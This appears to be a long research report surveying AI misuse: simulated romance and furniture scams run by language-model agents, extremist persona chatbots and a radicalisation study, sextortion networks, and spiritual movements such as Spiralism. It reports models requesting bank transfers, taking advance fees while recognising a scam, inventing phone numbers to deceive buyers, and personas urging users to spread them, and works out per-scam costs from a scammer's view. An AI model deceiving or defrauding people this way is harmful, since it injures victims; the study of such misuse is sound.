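The detailed figures come from EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), a press report on the paper. The researchers linked a synthetic dating site, a social network and a webmail service, and gave each of 19 models ten attempts. A run counted as complete if the agent emailed the target a bank transfer request with payment details. Human reviewers checked the system's classification of which runs were complete.

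Open-weight models completed 21 of the 190 runs (11.1%), and closed models completed none. Some smaller models could not get through all the steps, while the leading closed models generally stopped before asking for money. According to the abstract, the closed models stopped because of their safety features.

With only ten runs per model, a model that never finished could still have a true completion rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The closed models resisted plain requests, but the researchers did not try to trick any of the models into ignoring their guardrails, as a determined criminal would.

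The researchers' choice of endpoint also matters, because in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, senior staff take over before anyone asks for large sums. A closed model that kept up a romantic conversation with someone for weeks and then refused to request a transfer would still have done the job of most compound workers.

### What a completed scam cost

EconoTimes reports that the average completed run by an open-weight model cost about $0.20, while the average across all runs was about $0.30. The first figure is probably lower because the overall average includes closed models, which tend to cost more, and runs in which agents continued without making progress.

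If the $0.30 covers all 190 runs, the researchers spent about $57 to get 21 completed scams, or

$0.30 / 0.111 ≈ $2.70 per completed scam

A scammer could lower this cost by dropping the models that fail. Since the 21 completions came from at most 18 open-weight models, the best of them must have completed at least two of its ten runs. At $0.30 a run, that model would cost between $0.30 and $1.50 per completion. The $0.20 figure is too low for planning because it leaves out failed attempts.

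EconoTimes notes that the $0.20 covers only the model. A scam also needs accounts, replacements for banned accounts, someone to maintain the software and a way to launder the money. Gressel and colleagues' insiders reported paying $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a single profile, about what 230 to 330 runs of the agent cost.

The saving of more than 90% claimed in the abstract depends on the cost of human labour. The worker must cost more than $2 per scam if the AI costs $0.20, and more than $27 if it costs $2.70. Both figures are believable for weeks of courtship. But the paper lists longer interactions as something still to test, and a short simulated romance is bound to cost less than a real one that lasts two months.

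Cutting the cost of conversation also reduces the total cost of the business by a smaller percentage. In the Myanmar division where 87% of staff did the early chatting, cutting the cost of those workers by 90% would reduce total staff costs by about 78% if everyone cost the same, and by less if senior staff cost more, as they presumably do.

### When people do not comply

The researchers programmed the synthetic profiles to comply, which let them watch an agent go through the whole sequence. The test therefore measures whether a model can operate the websites, whether it will ask for money, and how much this costs. It cannot show how many real people would answer the first message or go on to send money.

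We can see how much this matters by adding real people's reluctance to the calculation. If *c* is the cost of a run, *s* the share of runs in which the agent gets as far as asking, and *q* the share of people who then pay, the cost per payment is

*c* / (*s* × *q*)

| Share of people who pay | Cost per payment, counting all runs | Cost per payment at $0.20 a run with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as in the simulation) | $2.70 | $0.20 |
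| 10% | $27 | $2 |
| 1% | $270 | $20 |
| 0.1% | $2,700 | $200 |

The shares are invented for illustration. The table also assumes every target costs the same, although in practice someone who never replies costs almost nothing and someone who argues for a month before refusing costs more than average.

Even the highest cost in the table is too low to deter romance baiters, whose victims often lose tens of thousands of dollars. At $2.70 per completed scam, an operation that took $10,000 from each victim would recover its model costs if one in about 3,700 of the people it asked for money paid. An operation that took $70 would need one in 26 to pay. Cheap models therefore make the most difference to small frauds, which previously earned too little to pay someone to write the messages.

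Cheap conversation could also change whom scammers pursue. *Cheap Date?* cites earlier work describing obvious, high-volume scam messages as an efficient way to find susceptible people. Sceptics recognise the scam and drop out before taking up scammers' time. Compounds drop doubtful targets early for a similar reason. If another month of messages costs less than a dollar, an operation has little reason to give up on someone who seems wary.

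### Open and closed models in a smaller swindle

Another simulation compares the two kinds of model more directly, although on a much quicker fraud. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) had ten models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The instructions described the offer without calling it a scam. Each model held 120 conversations with a copy of itself playing the buyer.

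| Models | All buyers who paid in advance | Most guarded buyers who paid in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models | 544 of 720 (76%) | 50 of 180 (28%) |
| Four closed models | 193 of 480 (40%) | 0 of 120 |

The closed models differed widely. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took an advance payment in only 25 conversations. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro took payment in 90 conversations and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 78. Sonnet took the money in 65 of the 105 conversations in which it had recognised a possible scam, sometimes reasoning that it really did intend to deliver.

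These results seem to conflict with *Cheap Date?*, which found that closed models' safeguards held. The most likely explanation is that a delivery fee looks like ordinary business, while an email asking a new romantic partner for a bank transfer looks like fraud. How well the closed models' safeguards work may therefore depend heavily on how obvious the crime is.

The guarded buyers wanted evidence that the seller was a real person they could find again if the deal went wrong. Several open-weight models invented that evidence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. Sonnet, GPT and Opus nearly always agreed to take payment on delivery instead, which prevents the theft. An open-weight model therefore had a clear advantage against guarded buyers without any fine-tuning.

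Counting only the seller's side, four of the open-weight models cost less than half a cent per payment, while Opus cost about 13 cents. Opus was therefore at least 26 times as expensive. A factor of about four comes from Opus persuading fewer buyers to pay in advance, and the rest comes from its higher cost per conversation. Both amounts are trivial next to a $70 fee, so a scammer would have more reason to avoid Opus for its behaviour than for its price.

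Squire cautions against comparing these success rates with those of real people. The buyers all wanted the furniture, and their instructions mentioned a simulation. Because the same model played both sides, a gullible buyer could also make a mediocre seller look skilful.

Squire ran all ten models, including the open-weight ones, through outside hosting services, so even the half-cent figure is a rental price. A group that already owned suitable hardware would pay only for electricity. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that fill in online surveys, where two subscription services cost $0.50 a run.

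### Why insiders thought captive labour was cheaper

The scam-compound insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 considered trafficked labour cheaper than paying an AI developer for each message. Short automated scams were already cheap, however. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), an agent that talked a simulated victim out of cryptocurrency took about two minutes and cost $0.12, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts. A romance that lasts for weeks may be far more expensive, because the cost of a conversation can grow much faster than its length.

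Unless other software intervenes, a model has to process the whole conversation again before each reply. If the two sides take turns, with *m* tokens in each message, a model that writes *n* replies processes about

*m* × *n*²

tokens of conversation in total. Doubling the length of the romance then quadruples the cost. The real romance frauds in *Making Sense of Scams* average 638 messages, so the scammer would write about 319. At 25 words, or 33 tokens, per message, the model would process roughly 3.4 million tokens.

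Software can reduce this by giving the model a summary of older messages. The AI partner in Gressel and colleagues' trial used daily summaries and the latest 20 messages, plus any new messages from that day. If this kept the input to about 3,000 tokens per reply, the total would fall to just under a million tokens. The next table uses assumed prices.

| Model | Whole conversation each time | Summary and recent messages |
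|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, at $0.30 per million tokens | $1 | $0.30 |
| Closed, at $5 per million tokens | $17 | $5 |

*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who posed as Ella, chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. If a captive worker costs $20 a day to house, feed and guard (another guess), that is $0.20 per target per day, or $12 over two months. The closed model would cost more than the worker if it processed the whole conversation each time, while the open-weight model would cost about 92% less. The insiders and *Cheap Date?* could both be right, because they were comparing different models with human labour.

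With summaries, even the closed model would be cheaper than the worker, so token prices may not fully explain why compounds still use workers. A compound saves little by replacing someone it has already paid a trafficker for and charges for his food. It would also need people to build and maintain the software, whereas its workers could already use ChatGPT by copying and pasting. Most of the people interviewed were low-level scammers, who may not have known what their bosses paid. Gressel and colleagues also note that developers' prices were falling.

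Labour costs are small compared with what a successful romance scam earns. If 1% of targets each lose $50,000, the average target is worth $500. Replacing a $12 worker with a $1 model saves $11 per target, but if the success rate fell from 1% to just 0.97%, the operation would lose $15 per target in income. If the model did better than the worker, as the AI seemed to in Gressel and colleagues' small trial, the extra income would far exceed the saving on labour. A manager with working scripts and experienced staff could reasonably refuse to switch until someone had tested the model on real victims.

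### Results without fine-tuning

According to EconoTimes, *Cheap Date?* used the same setup for all 19 models and did not adapt the prompts or tools to any of them. Squire also used the models without modifying them. Any advantage the open-weight models had in these tests therefore came from versions that anyone could download or rent, not from customising their parameters.

Fine-tuning might still help an operation that wanted to automate everything. It could make a capable model less likely to refuse to ask for money, or teach a small model to navigate websites more reliably. Either would probably raise the completion rate above 11.1%. But an operator could first try cheaper options, such as choosing the best model for the job, writing better instructions for it, or repeating a failed run for $0.30.

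The simulated scams involved befriending someone and asking for money, but not isolating or retaining anyone. A high-control group would need to stay in touch for much longer. At five replies a day and 3,000 tokens per reply, a year of conversation with one person would cost about $1.60 at the open-weight price assumed above and $27 at the closed-model price. For a thousand people, the cost would be roughly $1,600 or $27,000. A small sect might well care about the difference, although its members could write to fewer people themselves at no cost.

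## Extremist chatbots: FuehrerLLM and its precedents

Some extremists advertise their software, unlike scam operations, which hide theirs. In February 2026 Sarah Womer, an analyst who studies how violent groups use the internet, wrote on LinkedIn about FuehrerLLM, a project to build a language model devoted to Nazi ideology. The public evidence so far consists of plans and a social media page, but if the model worked as announced, it would be a clear case of an extremist movement recruiting with its own customised model.

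### What FuehrerLLM has shown

Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) summarises Womer's post. The project sought recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina. It planned to combine the model with a game. It also planned to decentralise the system and possibly raise money in cryptocurrency, which would make the project harder for companies to cut off.

The only working part of the project described in the summary is a page on X that claims to be automated by "FuehrerAI". Even if it is, a person or an ordinary chatbot with a short system prompt could write such posts. Womer thought the project was at an early stage. The summary mentions no finished model, no training data, and nobody who joined anything because of the project, and it doesn't identify an existing model the project was building on.

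Small Wars Journal nevertheless describes the combination of game and model as a pipeline from recruitment to radicalisation. That description would fit if the project had players and a model. It may never have either, since anyone hoping to raise money from sympathisers has a reason to announce more than he can build.

Neo-Nazis may want their own model even if a commercial one would serve them better. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, cite a comparison of how extremists adopt technology. Jihadists tend to regard a technology as morally neutral, whoever made it, while racially motivated extremists distrust technology companies and prefer to build things themselves. That preference would explain the ambition behind FuehrerLLM, but it does not make the project more likely to succeed.

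### Personas on other people's models

Extremist chatbots existed before FuehrerLLM, and most seem to have been existing models given a persona. In December 2025 the Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors extremist media, described custom chatbots that imitated Hitler's style and promoted his ideas, according to The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025). One was called "Fuhrer AI", which is almost the same as the name on the X page, but neither source connects the two.

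Gab, a far-right social network, had offered similar chatbots almost two years earlier. A WIRED headline from February 2024, listed in CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics*, describes them as "instructed to deny the Holocaust". The word "instructed" suggests that Gab used system prompts rather than training a model for the purpose, although a headline is weak evidence of how the chatbots were built.

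In the best-known test of an extremist persona, in January 2024, Jonathan Hall, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, tried Character.AI, where users create personas for others to talk to. Allen (2025) recounts in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* that Hall came across a persona whose creator described it as a senior Islamic State commander. It glorified the group and tried to recruit him. Hall then briefly made his own Osama bin Laden persona, which professed its extremist beliefs just as readily.

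Hall's test involved neither fine-tuning nor an open-weight model, because creators on Character.AI customise a persona by describing it and the model stays on the company's servers. Allen thinks the creator was probably joking or trying to shock. John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI* reports that Hall also said existing terrorist chatbots were "presented as fun and satirical models". A lonely teenager could still take the joke seriously and be influenced by it, but if he then volunteered to join the Islamic State through the chatbot, there would probably be nobody from the group there to accept him.

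Allen's own experiments on Character.AI came slightly closer to recruitment. A persona based on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola recommended a real neo-Nazi network in Australia as a place for him to start. Allen found no evidence that an extremist had made the persona, but sending users to an existing group is a recruiter's job, whatever the persona's creator intended. The personas varied in quality, and one named after the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch told Allen it was a thermal camera from the future.

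In *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, Neves (2026) reports that sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary laws do not bind them, promote "Freemanbot", a chatbot that offers them legal advice. Neves, who tracks extremists at the research firm Moonshot, does not say whether the chatbot's developers trained a model or wrote a prompt. He worries that bad advice will bring users into conflict with the courts and add to their sense of grievance. If so, Freemanbot might unintentionally help the movement keep believers, because someone who loses his case could take the defeat as proof that the courts are corrupt.

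Sovereign citizens also share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions and exchange prompts for getting the answers they want. They evidently find a general closed model useful, even though a specialised chatbot is available.

### Private models and the Islamic State

Islamic State supporters discuss open-weight models more clearly. Broekaert and Clarke examined mentions of such models, as of April 2026, on the group's main server on Rocket.Chat, a chat system its supporters host themselves. One user liked local models because they would not send his questions to companies "that may report you to the feds". He also complained that some models would not answer questions about bombs. Another used a local model to write code and called the result flawless. Neves found supporters discussing "dark" language models and asking how to use them.

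The model's open weights do matter here, but for secrecy rather than persuasion. A recruiter would gain less from that secrecy, because strangers have to be able to reach his chatbot, and any of them could be a police officer or a journalist.

Some neo-Nazis are also interested in models without guardrails. The founder of the neo-Nazi group The Base told followers to use a particular "uncensored" model, according to 404 Media's *Founder of new Nazi group The Base instructs followers*. He did not specify what they should ask it, and 404 Media had seen no evidence of whether or how they used it.

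| Case | Customisation | Known use | Known recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuehrerLLM | Unknown | A page on X that claims to be automated | None |
| Hitler chatbots | Personas, probably prompted | Unknown | None |
| Gab's chatbots of 2024 | Apparently instructions | Offered on Gab's service | None |
| Islamic State persona on Character.AI | A written description | Hall's test | None |
| Freemanbot | Unknown | Sovereign citizens promote it | None |
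| Islamic State supporters' local models | Downloaded models, no known training by supporters | Writing code, interest in weapons | None |

### How ten chatbots answered a radicalising user

Most of these cases show little about how a chatbot responds as someone moves from a grievance towards violence. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, simulated such users for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism. The UK government's AI Security Institute paid for the work. The study used whole conversations, while the ADL's test of open-weight models repeated single prompts.

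The researchers chose three subjects (antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants) and three stages of radicalisation. In the first stage, the simulated user was curious or aggrieved but held no extremist views. In the second he held them firmly, and in the third he wanted to act on them. For each combination of subject and stage, two analysts each had a separate conversation with every chatbot. They started from the same two prompts and then adapted their questions to the replies. With ten chatbots and ten prompts per conversation, this gave 180 conversations and 1,800 replies.

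The two analysts each scored both sets of replies from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements. A reply scored 1 if it discouraged harm or stuck to neutral facts, 3 if it partly accepted a hateful premise, 4 if it clearly reinforced one, and 5 if it endorsed or assisted harm.

| Chatbot | Type | Average score | Replies scoring 4 or 5, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab's Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
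| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama, through Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya, the successor to Gab's earlier chatbots, gave three times as many high-risk replies as the other nine chatbots combined. It often added conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned. It encouraged or escalated extremist ideas most consistently with users who were merely curious, doing so in 97% of its replies to them. It occasionally pushed back, mostly when the subject was violence. Apple and Google banned Gab's social network app in 2017, but Gab's AI app entered both companies' stores in February 2026.

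Dukić and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's architecture and system prompt affect the risk more than the subject of the conversation does. Their results support the view that the choice of chatbot matters most, but the researchers saw only the replies, so they could not tell whether Gab had trained Arya's views into its parameters or put them in its instructions. Public access to the weights doesn't explain the pattern, because Arya is not an open-weight model and DeepSeek-R1, the only model the researchers classed as open-weight, scored the same as ChatGPT.

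Companions averaged 2.0 and the mainstream general chatbots 1.5. About 6% of the companions' replies were high-risk, compared with 2% for the general chatbots, but Nomi produced two-thirds of the companions' high-risk replies. The researchers had also configured the companions as loyal, "judgement-free" and "edgy" friends. Such a character is likely to agree with a bitter user, so part of the difference may come from the set-up rather than from companion apps in general.

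That possible flaw also suggests how little customisation a group might need. Character.ai averaged only 1.6 when it played an edgy friend, yet a persona on the same service had tried to recruit Hall for the Islamic State. The two tests were about two years apart and probably used different models, but the different character descriptions likely explain much of the contrast.

Replies became riskier as conversations went on. The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, and it ended one conversation about feminism by saying it would no longer defend feminism. Claude's average did not change. However, the analysts had instructions to press harder wherever a chatbot accepted a harmful idea or contradicted itself, so later questions may have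 been harder to answer safely. Real users might also drop a subject sooner or return to it over a much longer period.

The mainstream chatbots were also no more cautious with users who wanted to act (1.7 on average) than with curious ones (1.8). Dukić and colleagues find this worrying because they expected stronger resistance near the point of violence. Scores already close to 1 have little room to fall, but that explanation is weaker for the companions, which scored 2.1 and 2.0.

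The mainstream models' scores also do not predict whether they will give practical help with violence. ASIS International reports that in another 2026 test, eight of ten leading chatbots helped simulated attackers in more than half of their replies.

Dukić and colleagues' study involved no real users, so it measures what chatbots reply, not how the replies affect people. It matters for recruitment mainly because it shows that an organisation with strong views already offers anyone with a phone a chatbot, Arya, that promotes those views. It is not known whether Arya has converted anyone.

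### The case for concern

Personal recruitment takes a lot of work. *When AI Agents Recruit*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the example of Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who recruited for the Islamic State from Syria. His informal manner and reputation for religious authority won him a following on Facebook and Telegram. A chatbot could talk to thousands of people at any hour, far more than one recruiter could befriend.

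It could also do so in many languages. Aman Abdurrahman, who founded an Indonesian group loyal to the Islamic State, became known for translating Arabic jihadist works while in prison. His translations inspired many Indonesians to join, according to RSIS. Software can now translate such works in minutes.

When someone talks privately with a chatbot, nobody else is present to object or raise the alarm. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, points out that whenever the authorities have disrupted someone's radicalisation in the past, other people could see at least part of it. Each chatbot session can also start from the most extreme point of the last one, so the user may not notice how far his views have shifted.

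*The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) argues that British law has a similar gap. If a chatbot spends weeks urging someone towards terrorism, the conversation does not break terrorism law unless the person starts preparing an attack or obtains instructions for one. Encouraging a chatbot is not a crime, and no other human receives what it writes. Even someone who built the chatbot to radicalise people would probably escape prosecution under terrorism law. Hall suggests that any new offence should cover making or supplying software designed to stir up racial, religious or similar hatred, because it would be too hard to prove that a chatbot was designed to produce specifically terrorist content.

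Extremist movements also need far fewer successes than sects do. Suppose 100,000 people used an extremist chatbot and one in 10,000 then attacked somebody (both figures are invented). A sect that converted people at that rate would gain only ten members and would give up on the method. But *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) reports 52 attacks by lone actors in the West that year, so ten attacks would equal almost a fifth of that total.

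The nearest real case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021, when he was 19. He had spent weeks talking to a Replika companion he regarded as his girlfriend and an angel, which had indulged his fantasy of being an assassin. Allen calls this the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalise himself towards political violence, though a French case then before the courts might prove similar. RSIS adds two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024 after they had talked extensively with chatbots and pledged allegiance to the Islamic State. It considers that the chatbots in all three cases reinforced beliefs that came from elsewhere.

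No extremist group built or ran Chail's companion, so the case is evidence that an agreeable chatbot can be dangerous to a disturbed person, but not that a movement can use one to recruit.

### Why sceptics are unconvinced

Extremists have talked about AI much more than they have recruited with it. Klepper (2025) reports in *Making nightmares into reality* that an Islamic State supporter urged others in late 2025 to make intelligence agencies' fears about AI recruitment come true. American lawmakers also heard that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda had run workshops on using AI. But Marcus Fowler, a former CIA officer whom Klepper interviewed, described the groups' more sophisticated uses as still "aspirational".

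The Islamic State's published advice supports him. In June 2025 the magazine of its Afghan branch declared the use of AI a religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted the statement. The magazine recommended a commercial chatbot with good privacy and suggested asking AI for business ideas, such as selling modest fashion. Broekaert and Clarke found the magazine naive about AI. They also note that the group has long used Telegram bots to spread material and connect supporters, but that many of these bots follow fixed rules and contain no language model.

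Better propaganda may do little for groups that already have plenty. Hall observes that extremely persuasive terrorist propaganda exists without AI, including the far right's veneration of past attackers as saints. He also expects terrorists to use powerful general models for propaganda instead of building specialized ones. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI-made propaganda and translation had increased the Islamic State's audience or recruitment, but they warn that even a handful of extra supporters could have lethal consequences.

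Recruitment also depends heavily on other people, as the studies of the Unification Church found. Wanndy ran a Telegram group and talked to followers individually, so they gained both a community and a friend. A chatbot could imitate the friend more easily than the community. Allen points out that until such personas can seek people out, someone has to look for one and keep talking to it. Most people who would search for an Islamic State commander to chat with are either joking or already interested.

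The argument about needing other people is weaker for terrorism than for sects. Hall notes that in recent years terrorist organisations have mostly inspired attacks in Great Britain instead of taking part in them. A sect needs members who attend meetings and work, but a movement that only wants to inspire violence doesn't need its followers to meet anyone. A chatbot might therefore inspire a man who was never going to join a group, even though it cannot provide a community.

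AI agents could remove the other obstacle by making first contact. RSIS thinks a recruiter could use them to find vulnerable people, approach them through invented personas and lead them into private groups. It proposes banning AI agents from contacting strangers, even for harmless purposes. The dating apps that Anthropic uncovered have already shown that software can maintain thousands of false identities at once, but their users were hoping to hear from someone, and a stranger who starts talking about holy war is easier to ignore.

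RSIS, however, still finds no evidence of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. Hall wrote a year earlier that he was unaware of any chatbot designed for that purpose. FuehrerLLM became public after his report and may be the first counterexample, but only if somebody completes it.

This lack of cases is more informative than the same lack among scam operations, because terrorism investigators want to know how a suspect came to his beliefs and often search his devices. These searches have uncovered conversations with chatbots. An 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser arrested in Vienna in 2025 had ChatGPT logs containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives. If purpose-built chatbots were recruiting many attackers, investigators would probably have found conversations with them by now. A few cases could still be missing, because trials take years and many foiled plots never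 become public.

### Networks that control minors through blackmail

The 764 network fits the idea of coercive control better than any of the movements above. Its members befriend children online and then control them through blackmail. They may never meet a victim, but with only a phone they can make it very hard for her to leave, by threatening to expose her if she stops replying.

764 belongs to a larger network, the Com, which also includes cybercriminals. Neves reports that at least 5,040 people and organisations were harmed in cases related to the Com over the past five years, and thinks the true figure is probably much higher.

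Moonshot found people selling AI tools in channels linked to this network. The advertised uses included uncovering private information, harassing people and producing abusive images. One tool, still in development, was supposed to include a chat assistant that would search databases for victims. These advertisements are evidence of interest in automating the search for targets, but weaker evidence that the tools work or that anyone has used them on a child, since sellers have reason to exaggerate.

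Neves does not describe any case in which a language model befriended, threatened or gave orders to a minor, or any use of a fine-tuned open-weight model for this purpose. These groups have a stronger motive to remove guardrails than a sect or a romance scammer does, because a closed model should refuse to threaten a child and its developer could report the request. But many members may want the control for its own sake, and they would have little reason to hand it over to software.

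## Religious chatbots and spiritual movements that formed around AI

Religious teachers already offer chatbots that answer from their own doctrine, mostly to comfort and advise people. Offering one is no sign that a teacher controls his followers, but these chatbots are the closest public example of what a sect might build, and they indicate how much customisation it would need. Many people already take personal questions to software. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites Pew research finding that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

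### Chatbots built on a teacher's words

ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes three religious chatbots. Jaggi Vasudev, the Indian guru known as Sadhguru, has an app that answers questions from a database of his teachings. The self-help author Deepak Chopra has "Digital Deepak", which draws on decades of his talks and writings. GitaGPT gives advice through avatars of the god Krishna and relies on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. Vikas Sahu runs it for free alongside a full-time job building websites.

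Answering from a fixed collection of texts suggests that a chatbot uses document retrieval, probably with a system prompt telling it to imitate the teacher's manner. The developers might also have fine-tuned the models, but ABC News does not mention this, and none of the three chatbots would need it.

Even a chatbot with no doctrine can do some of a guru's work. When Kripa Vaidyanathan's 27-year-old niece died in a car crash, the family consulted a well-known guru. He told the niece's mother that the death was karma and that she should use the opportunity to connect with her inner nature. The family turned to ChatGPT instead. Vaidyanathan found this easier because the chatbot did not judge them. They have since found a kinder guru, but his time is limited.

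The religion scholar Liz Bucar tested the chatbot Digital Deepak for Religion News Service's *How Deepak Chopra’s AI spirituality is hijacking spiritual hunger* (2025). According to Northeastern University's summary of her article, the chatbot contains Chopra's entire body of work and costs $10 a month. When Bucar asked what it owed her as a student, it said it was not a guru in the traditional sense. When she asked about Chopra's appearance in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, it mentioned "external affiliations or misunderstandings" and told her that her own discernment was what mattered.

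One person's conversation is not enough to tell whether Chopra's team wrote that evasion into the instructions or the model generated it without being told to. A high-control group would want a chatbot that deflects criticism of its leader, and this one did so without anyone having to remove a guardrail. The rest of the answer would not suit such a group, which wants members to defer to the leader's judgement instead of their own.

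The Independent's *Thousands flock to ‘AI Jesus’ for gaming, relationship advice* reports that a journalist found an earlier, separate GitaGPT lacked filters for casteism and misogyny. The chatbot also called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a "great leader". The Bhagavad Gita predates Modi, so the praise must have come from the underlying model or the developer's instructions. Sahu trusts his own version because he believes Krishna could not steer anyone wrong, but users cannot easily tell which parts of an answer come from the scripture.

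Commercial Jesus chatbots also give different answers about doctrine. When Daily Maverick (2025) asked several of them about hell, one described eternal torment and another eternal separation from God. One answer from each chatbot is weak evidence, since the same model can word its reply differently each time. According to the article, companies seeking advertising revenue will probably adjust their chatbots' theology over time to keep the most people engaged. A sect would have a different incentive, because a strict doctrine that repels most people may hold its members together.

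AI News' *Spiritual influencers say sentient AI can help you solve life’s mysteries* (2025) describes The Architect, a chatbot that the spiritual influencer Robert Edward Grant offers his followers. He promised that it would answer virtually all of life's existential questions for anyone who approached it "with the right conscious intention". Because of that condition, a follower who gets a bad answer can blame herself rather than the software.

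### Looking for a sect with its own model

There seems to be no public case of a high-control group using its own model on members or recruits. General web and news searches found none, but the research left out court records, former members' forums and searches for particular groups by name, where a case would be most likely to appear. The few pages checked from the 2026 volume of the *International Journal of Coercion, Abuse, and Manipulation* don't mention AI. They include the opening of Cramer and Stillwell's *SINCERE* (2026), which is about counselling transgender survivors of partner violence. Those pages and the front matter of a 2025 issue are far too small a sample to rule out a relevant article elsewhere in the journal.

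CIFS, the Australian support network, lists social media, YouTube channels, podcasts, online forums and private groups as places where high-control groups now recruit, but its account of recruitment does not mention chatbots. This is some evidence that chatbots are not yet a common route into these groups, at least among the families who contact CIFS.

We can infer less from this absence than from the absence of extremist cases, because a sect's private chatbot might come to light only if someone left and described it. Even then, a former member might mention it only in passing, since it would be a minor grievance compared with harms such as losing their children.

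A group could also influence chatbots without running one. *Cults, Authoritarian Control, and the Fight for Democracy*, from Steven Hassan's organisation Freedom of Mind, claims that cult insiders remove criticism from Wikipedia and that AI models trained on those pages then repeat the flattering version as if it were neutral. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing models' descriptions of a group before and after such edits. Models are also trained on news reports and former members' writing, which a group cannot edit.

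### Spiralism

Spiralism, the best-documented religious movement involving chatbots, had no teacher. It is a loose set of beliefs about "the Spiral", a mystical force that followers associate with consciousness and the awakening of AI. The AI researcher Adele Lopez described it in September 2025 in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She says she read hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit.

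A typical case began in April 2025, when a user reported that ChatGPT had "awakened" or that a being had emerged from it. In May the user posted a long manifesto on Reddit introducing this persona, and the two began to call themselves a "dyad". The user's earlier interests then largely disappeared from the account. By June or July, the chatbot was writing most of the posts, and the user was sometimes just copying messages between two chatbots.

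Many users also took on a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights, or short texts called "seeds" meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez says these projects appeared very consistently, but CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports them in about 30% of cases. If the 30% figure is right, most people who believed they had awakened a chatbot did little to spread the belief.

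In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez said she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Lopez later counted about 10,000 in 2025 across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. Lopez says 190 million people used ChatGPT each day, so that is about one case for every 19,000 daily users. The count excludes anyone who never posted, but Spiralism evidently owed much of its size to the number of people using ChatGPT.

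A sect would not have such an audience. At the same rate, if 1,000 people used a similar chatbot, there would be about a 5% chance that even one became a believer. A leader who set out to create believers would probably have a higher success rate than software that produced them by accident, but he would need a much higher one to gain a following.

### How belief spread without a leader

Nearly all of Lopez's cases began with GPT-4o, a closed model that its users had not fine-tuned. She compared three changes to ChatGPT with the sudden rise in cases at the start of April 2025.

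| Change to ChatGPT | Date in 2025 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Update to GPT-4o | 27 March | Just before the rise |
| Memory of past conversations | 10 April | Shortly after it began |
| Release that critics blamed for flattery | 28 April | Weeks after it began |

Lopez therefore considers the March update the main cause. Timing alone cannot prove this, and users say the memory feature helped. Memory would at least have let a persona persist from one conversation to the next, so that people felt they were meeting the same being again.

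Nobody had to design this process. A user who talked to ChatGPT about consciousness or the meaning of life might get a reply written as if the model were becoming conscious. If she answered with excitement, the model was more likely to continue in the same way, because it predicts text that fits the conversation so far. The user then posted the result, and readers who tried the seeds could get something similar. Lopez tried a few herself on ChatGPT 5, the successor to GPT-4o, and about half worked.

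Some personas asked their users to spread the message. A persona could reach new people only if its users posted about it, so personas that encouraged posting became more common in public posts. This would happen even if no model or user intended it.

Lopez treats the recurrence of the same themes among very different people as evidence that the themes arose independently. Some users were upset to find that others had "stolen" their insights. But all these people were talking to the same model, so they were bound to get similar answers. Users could still see that agreement as many people independently confirming one truth. In a high-control group, this confirmation comes from people who already agree with one another, whereas here thousands of people, most of whom had never met, got it from one model.

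Shipley argues that AI can act as a charismatic figure without founding a church or gathering disciples. That describes the private conversations well, but Spiralism recruited poorly in public. In *A Religion With No Church*, Brinsa (2026) relays a report from The Verge that many Spiralist accounts attracted little or no engagement. Some followers seemed to be writing text for future models to train on. Others tried to build custom chatbots to keep the doctrine alive, so customisation sometimes resulted from the belief rather than causing it.

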